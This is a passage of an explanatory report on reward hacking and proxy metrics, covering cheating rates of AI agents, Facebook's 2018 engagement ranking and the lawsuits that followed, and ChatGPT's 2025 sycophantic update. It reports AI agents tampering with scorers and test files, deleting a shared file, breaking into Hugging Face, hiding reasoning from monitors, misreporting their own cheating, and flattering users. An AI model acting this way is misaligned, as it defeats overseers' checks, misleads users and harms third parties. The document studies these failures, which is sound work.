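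*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a more lenient definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. If the website's starting state is the base, hacking begins only after the fifth row of the table, when *U* drops below 16. The boat's behaviour clearly counts as hacking if typical human play is the base, because most human players finish the race. It is also easier in practice to make a proxy unhackable under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its correction method does so.

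### How often leading models cheat

Language models now do much of their work as agents, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes tests. Recent measurements of how often they cheat range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of the spread comes from testers using different tasks and counting different things.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of the figures on reward hacking. In tests that the evaluation group METR published in June 2025, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. The rate was still 80% when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", 95% when they asked for only methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when they included a story about helping Alzheimer's research. Some of these differences may be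 due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the reward hacking. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

In June 2026 the company behind the Cursor code editor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This counts as cheating because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself, though an employer might welcome the same behavior from a programmer.

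*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or broke the task's rules. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed cases.

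The broadest comparison of current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent at PocketOS similarly deleted a volume to get past an obstacle.

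| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be noise, but the order in the middle is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. That difference would matter to a company deploying the model, but the average hides it. The measure also counts deleting a file the same as taking a trivial shortcut. Gray Swan keeps its test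 items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they would call the same behaviour cheating. The firm pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

It is unclear whether cheating increases as models become more capable. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for one company's models in each study, and a third study that found the opposite. Gray Swan's results fit AISI's view. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, so a developer can apparently reduce cheating without giving up capability.

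An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. A company that tests one agent and deploys hundreds is repeating Waymo's mistake with remote assistance, which was an adequate safeguard for one car but failed when used for a fleet.

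Reward hacking has also harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

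### Is such a model working as built?

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) discusses an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Ward argues that "nothing malfunctioned", because the models pursued the objective they had been given.

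The boat race supports his argument even better. The reinforcement learning algorithm was supposed to find behaviour that earned more reward, and it did. It had no bug to fix, and a more powerful algorithm would only have circled the lagoon more efficiently. The same was true of the hospital algorithm, where better predictions of cost would not have moved the sicker patient up the list.

On the other hand, "built" normally implies that somebody chose the design, and nobody at OpenAI wrote, reviewed or approved the loop in the lagoon. They also could not have worked it out from the reward alone. Skalse and colleagues point out that training often ends in behaviour that is not the best available even by the proxy reward, and that better training can change behaviour suddenly and unexpectedly. OpenAI wrote in its post that such behaviour violates the basic engineering principle that systems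 should be reliable and predictable. The AI Incident Database files the boat race under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and marks it as unintentional.

A model can also learn behavior beyond what earned the reward. Rogero reports Anthropic's finding that models which had learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Developers who rewarded passing tests had created the conditions for sabotage, but it would be odd to say they had built the models to sabotage.

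As at PocketOS, whether a program functioned as built depends on the specification used to judge it. The boat program's only specification was the score, and the program met it. AISI's models were given written rules and broke them, so they failed by that standard even if their training had rewarded similar behaviour. The chess case is harder to classify because the instruction to win came in a prompt, while the rewards that shaped o3 came earlier, from other tasks. Its behaviour therefore cannot show that it did what its training rewarded.

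Engineers can decide what to repair by asking what more training on the same reward would do. If it would make the behaviour more common, as with the boat, the fault is in the reward, and engineers who treat the program as defective will look in the wrong place. If the reward already penalises the behaviour and the model has not learned to avoid it, more or better training may help. Current language models often have both problems. Rogero describes evidence from Alibaba's Qwen team that successful cheating during training reinforces itself, so a model can break its written rules because training rewarded it for doing so.

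Perhaps developers should not treat every gap between the reward and the task as a mistake. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare rewards to contracts, which cannot cover every situation. They argue that researchers routinely cannot specify a perfect reward and should design systems on the assumption that some divergence will remain. This is a fair defence of developers in general, but it is weak when they could have found a particular gap within a few hours.

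### Which checks find a hackable reward

Somebody could have found the gap in CoastRunners in advance by asking how many points a boat could earn without finishing. If a loop yields *g* points and takes *T* seconds, it earns about *gH*/*T* points in a game lasting *H* seconds, ignoring the time it takes to get there. If that exceeds what a good player earns on the full course, training is likely to favour the loop as soon as the program finds it. The calculation needs only the value of the targets and the time they take to reappear. This approach works less well for an agent with access to a computer, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do.

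Developers can instead train a program on the reward in a safe setting and watch what it does, which is how OpenAI found the loop. Pan and others, cited by Skalse and colleagues, deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. But this check can miss the problem, as the table for the website shows. True value rises at first, so a short trial looks like a success. In some experiments, true value then collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. A trial with a weaker model can also mislead. According to Rogero, models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) therefore tests 13 leading models on chains of tasks as well as single ones, with realistic chances to cheat, such as skipping a verification step.

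A common precaution with coding agents is to keep some tests hidden from them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with an AI judge that reads the agent's work and a detector for edits to the test files, and checked them against human review. The AI judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, while the hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests can catch an agent that has written the expected answers into its code, but they check only the result, so they will pass a correct solution that the agent copied from somewhere it should not have looked.

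AI judges also make mistakes, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks whose use a program can detect. This gives a reliable count, but only of the shortcuts someone thought to plant. Efroni also uses them to test whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits it does not mention.

Tests produce far too many transcripts for people to read, so reviewers rely on AI monitors. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which such monitors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If cheating were ten times rarer in ordinary use and the monitors made errors at the same rate, there would be about 15 false alarms for each real one. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review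 tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed some.

Asking the model whether it cheated is even less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating action, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Penalising models in training whenever a monitor spots suspicious reasoning makes the monitor's verdict part of the reward, and so another proxy. Rogero cites research in which this taught models to hide their reasoning and continue cheating.

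The same can happen to any published cheating rate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when a developer calls a new model safer than the last, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. A developer who adjusts training until the score improves may get a model that cheats less, or one that cheats in ways the tests do not cover. To tell which, an evaluator needs new scenarios that played no part in the adjustment, and people to read a sample of the transcripts in which the monitor found no cheating.

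## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the trials over platform design

In early 2018 Facebook began using a score for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) to help rank posts in the News Feed, the list users see when they open Facebook. This one proxy thus influenced what billions of people read. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted the change to strengthen the bonds between users and improve their well-being. The company also had a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site, according to internal documents quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021).

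### How the score worked

Facebook built the first version of the ranking change in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* says that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Facebook also used earlier experiments to estimate how much more people posted when they received extra likes or comments.

The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like and 5 for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

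Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post. A friend has put up a holiday photo, and somebody in a group for the user's town has complained about new parking charges. (The counts are invented, and the multiplier of 1 for friends is an assumption.)

| | Holiday photo | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, 1 point each | 70 likes: 70 | 20 likes: 20 |
| Reactions, 5 points each | 8 "love": 40 | 40 "angry": 200 |
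| Significant comments, 30 points each | 2 comments: 60 | 10 comments: 300 |
| Total | 170 | 520 |
| Closeness | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| **Score** | **170** | **260** |

The photo has more than three times as many likes and the full multiplier, but the complaint still scores higher, with most of its points coming from comments. "This is an absolute disgrace" contains five different words, so it adds as many points as a kind message to a grieving friend. Jenna Burrell of the non-profit Data & Society told CNN that the research behind the scale looked quite limited, because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

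For each user and post, the real system estimated the chance *pᵢ* of each kind of interaction, multiplied it by that interaction's points *wᵢ*, and added up the results. It then ranked posts by roughly this sum times the closeness figure *c*, or *c* × Σ *wᵢpᵢ*. One component, "downstream MSI", also counted the comments and reshares that a post would probably attract as it spread from user to user.

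### What Facebook's staff warned and found

One Facebook employee asked colleagues whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would give the feed a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation.

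In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so he had a stake in this, but an internal Facebook memo that November supported him. It showed that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and a check of 13 other popular publishers and domains showed that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

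Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages. The first cut, in 2018, reduced it and the other reactions to 4 points, according to The Washington Post. The last column below shows the parking complaint's score if only the angry weight changes. The holiday photo stays at 170.

| Points for an angry reaction | When | Score of the parking complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Launch in early 2018 | 260 |
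| 4 | Later in 2018 | 240 |
| 1.5 | Before September 2020 | 190 |
| 0 | Planned for about 1 October 2020 | 160 |

The photo ranks first only after the last cut, and one more significant comment would raise the complaint to 175, above the photo again. Metz quotes a July 2020 planning document showing that staff had considered 0.5 as well as zero, and had consulted the communications team about which would be "more externally defendable".

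After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the best internal evidence that the weight had affected what people saw, although the press accounts do not give the size of the effect.

A different safeguard worked poorly on the most popular posts. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software flagged as bad, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to keep them at the top.

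In spring 2020 the company reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this slowed the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Under that condition, if a change stopped people from arguing under misleading posts, the resulting loss of interactions would count against launching it.

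### Why the company's tests could miss the effect

Facebook said it had tested the score three times on a subset of users before the launch, at different strengths, as it would any ranking change. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman, who noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a statement to Fox Business for *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for people than the alternative. Its own memos support part of this, since posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful.

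Stone is surely right that one ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, but the researchers had claimed only that it rewarded outrage. Facebook may also have tested the change honestly and still missed this effect, because such a test gives the new ranking to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Publishers have little reason to change what they write while nearly all their readers are on the old system. They adapt after the launch, when the new points determine how many people they reach.

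Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted in this way. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". These accounts come from the parties, and it suited them to blame Facebook for their conduct. Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence at the time.

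Before launching the new scale, Facebook could have looked for the danger by asking what a publisher would post if it only wanted points. It could also have ranked an ordinary week of old posts under the new scale and had people read the ones that rose furthest, though this would have shown only what the scale favoured among existing posts.

### What experiments on ranking have found

The internal documents show what rose in the feed and how some publishers responded, but they contain little evidence about whether the feed changed its readers. The largest experiments on that question took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, let academics alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part.

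Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and randomly switched some of them to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, so the normal ranking was apparently promoting uncivil content while filtering out some untrustworthy sources. Their political views and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, the same team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Those people saw less political news and knew less about the news, but there was again no detectable effect on polarisation. Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources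 by about a third and found no significant effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

These null results are hard to dismiss because the samples were so large, but they do not show that the 2018 ranking was harmless. The experiments began in late September 2020, days before Facebook planned to set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, so they used a milder ranking than the 2018 one as the comparison. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study period. The researchers also changed only individuals' feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same, so their experiments, like Facebook's own tests, could not show what happens when parties and publishers write for the ranking.

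More recent work has moved to X, formerly Twitter, where researchers can study the feed without the company's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in early 2023 and compared the posts that the ranking selected for them with the latest posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts selected by the ranking, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. These gaps are moderate because the accounts people follow are already angry about politics. Users said the political posts selected by the ranking made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

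Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues tested how such posts affect readers in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. About 1,250 people used it for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Those who saw fewer of these posts came to feel about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the American population. However, this was a quick response to a strong intervention, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts.

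*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, may help explain why the earlier Facebook experiments found so little. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted toward conservative positions on some questions. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. Neither switch changed how hostile people felt toward the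 other party.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking can select angrier political posts than a chronological feed does, and fair evidence that a feed can shift some opinions by a few points. Nobody has measured what the 2018 change did to politics as a whole. Measuring that would require something like two separate versions of Facebook, each with its own publishers, but the company launched the change everywhere.

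### Defects in a product that works as designed

Courts dealt with harm from products that worked as intended long before platforms ranked posts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Missing or inadequate warnings are a separate kind of defect.

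A single Nest smoke alarm with a cracked sensor would have a manufacturing defect. But the feature that let people silence the alarm by waving a hand was in every unit, as its designers intended, so an injured owner would have to argue that the design was defective. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

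Under the second test, the finding about angry reactions would count against Facebook, because an alternative design that set their weight to zero reduced harmful content without reducing user activity. But American claims about ranking, unlike those about smoke alarms, must also overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor killed in the Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had radicalised the murderer by favouring divisive material. A federal appeals court rejected her claims because it regarded arranging other people's posts as part of publishing them.

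### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawyers for a young woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley, avoided the obstacle by suing over features that work the same way whatever the posts contain. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, and recommendations chosen to hold the user's attention. The harm at issue was compulsive use and its effect on her mental health, not political anger. In November 2025, before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl decided that a jury could consider whether such features cause harm independently of the content.

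On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., who was then 20. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design* reports votes of 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. The jury also found that each company had failed to warn adequately of a danger and that a reasonable platform designer would have done so, according to *Verdict Form Meta* and *Verdict Form YouTube*. *Verdict Form Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* records that the jury found clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud by Meta, which was required for punitive damages.

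The jury never decided whether Instagram or YouTube had a design defect in the strict legal sense. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court held that social media platforms are not products, so the product liability claims did not reach the jury. To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the company did not behave as a reasonable designer would have, so internal warnings like those about the angry reaction are valuable evidence. In a claim over a defective product, the argument is mainly about the product itself.

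Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. She ruled that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as Godoy reported for Reuters. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

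Later cases have had mixed results. The plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection and received nothing. Meta said he had averaged under ten minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial*. In May, Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled a rural Kentucky school district's suit for a total of about $27 million. The suit was the first test case among about 1,200 similar ones, Fortune (2026) reported.

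### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

New Mexico's case also targeted platform design, along with Meta's statements to the public. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, Meta owed $375 million. In August the judge in the same case ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community. He found them "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. He ordered Meta to establish the $567 million fund, which brought the total to $942 million, and to adopt new safety measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that nobody yet knows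 how well the measures would protect young people, and that Meta plans to appeal.

The largest case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, and the company settled with 51 states and territories on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the payments at $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.2 billion if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions. Meta admitted no liability. Lawsuits by private plaintiffs and school districts continue.

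Since no part of Instagram had broken, the settlement changes its design. By default, teenagers will lose access after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 am, and they will not see how many likes a post has. They can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. These measures limit teenagers' exposure to the ranking or let them opt out of it, but they also create a new target that somebody could game. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours, so the drafters had to exclude short clips strung together and videos padded with silence from this exemption. An independent auditor will monitor Meta's compliance.

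### The critics' case on science and speech

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks the verdicts rest on bad science. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) draws on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for the small number of people who cannot stop using social media although it seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority, including most children. Much of the research relies on self-reports, and some findings have not held up when others tried to repeat them.

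Experiments on mental health also find small average effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who deactivated for only one week. These averages are weak evidence that the platforms harm everyone, but they are compatible with severe harm to a few people. The Los Angeles jury had to decide about one person and had evidence of her own history. Nesi herself argues that keeping the word for the few strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. The science is a greater problem for New Mexico's ruling because it concerns teenagers across the state.

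Masnick also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's speech as design defects, which would make Section 230 meaningless without Congress repealing it. Infinite scrolling would be unlikely to keep people awake if the videos were dull, so it is hard to say that the posts played no part in K.G.M.'s harm. Kuhl's answer works fairly well for a notification at 2 am or a video that starts by itself, because a company can change either one without judging the content of any post. It works less well for recommendations, because recommending posts means choosing which ones to show.

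The Supreme Court has left room for argument about whether the First Amendment protects feeds like Facebook's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression when they follow the platform's own standards. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. A score made of likes, emojis and comments comes close to that description, but Facebook also demotes posts it considers harmful, and those demotions look much more like editing. If the law protected only the editing, a company would have a reason to present its whole feed as editorial judgement.

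### The EU's new rules on defective products

The claim that failed in Los Angeles because it did not involve a "product" would have a stronger legal basis in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was negligent.

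That definition does not require a malfunction. Courts must consider the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, the effect of other products it can be expected to work with, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. These factors cover most of the ways a system can do harm without malfunctioning, including through an unsafe combination of sound parts.

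A malfunction still makes the victim's case easier, because the court presumes that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A person harmed by a product that worked as designed needs another argument, such as that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. The court also presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, which could matter where the best evidence is an internal memo. Makers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this would be difficult for a company whose own staff had described the problem.

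The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A teenager with diagnosed depression could therefore bring a claim, but a voter who thinks Facebook has coarsened politics could not. PocketOS could not have used the directive either, because it excludes companies' losses and data used for professional purposes. It is not yet settled whether the directive covers how a social network ranks posts. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, information is not a product and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, so European judges will have to separate a feed's design from its posts, as Kuhl did.

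## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI began using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give replies as an additional signal in ChatGPT's training. The resulting update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, praised users so excessively that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with people or flatters them more than the facts or good judgement warrant.

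OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI watched early use for two days, then changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation) late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

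These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account short on detail, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage, but for "an AI personality bug".

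The withdrawal did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. But OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding.

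### How several rewards combine

OpenAI trains each update in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, several reward signals score its own replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. When the signals conflict, what the model learns depends on their relative weights.

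Engineers test many training adjustments separately and then combine them. The April update combined several, including the ratings signal, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It said the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

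An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. The primary signal gives the frank reply 8 points and the flattering one 5. Users' ratings give the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9, and so does a second new signal, which scores how well a reply suits what the model remembers about the user. The total reward is a weighted average of the three scores.

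| Weights | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8 | 5 | 5% |
| Primary 0.7, ratings 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 29% |
| Primary 0.7, memory 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 29% |
| Primary 0.4, ratings 0.3, memory 0.3 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 77% |

An engineer who tests either new signal alone finds that the frank reply still scores highest, and may find that the signal helps in other cases. For example, the primary signal might give 7 points to a program with a hidden bug and 6.5 to a working one, while users who have run both rate them 2 and 8. If the users' ratings have a weight of 0.3 and the primary signal 0.7, the working program wins by 6.95 to 5.5.

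For the business plan, however, the frank reply scores 3 points higher on the primary signal and 4 points lower on each new one. It falls behind once the new signals carry more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight. One change gives them 30% and both give them 60%, so the ranking flips only when both are made.

The last column assumes that the model started out giving each reply half the time, and uses a formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(βΔ), where Δ is its reward minus the frank reply's and β, here 1, is the strength of the optimisation. The share of flattering replies therefore rises gradually as Δ grows, although the ranking flips suddenly when Δ passes zero. Either change alone raises that share from 5% to 29%, so testers who counted flattering replies could have noticed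 the shift before anyone combined the changes.

As with the boat in CoastRunners, stronger optimisation would make things worse. With β at 2, the share in the last row rises to 92%. The model would earn a high reward for sycophancy, which the Model Spec discouraged.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and had the models score them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

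They trace the bias to the people whose comparisons train the reward model. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. In ChatGPT, the person who asked the question also gives the thumbs rating.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1.2 points would return the share of flattering replies to half, where it was before training, but no lower. The penalty also requires a program that can detect such agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's errors.

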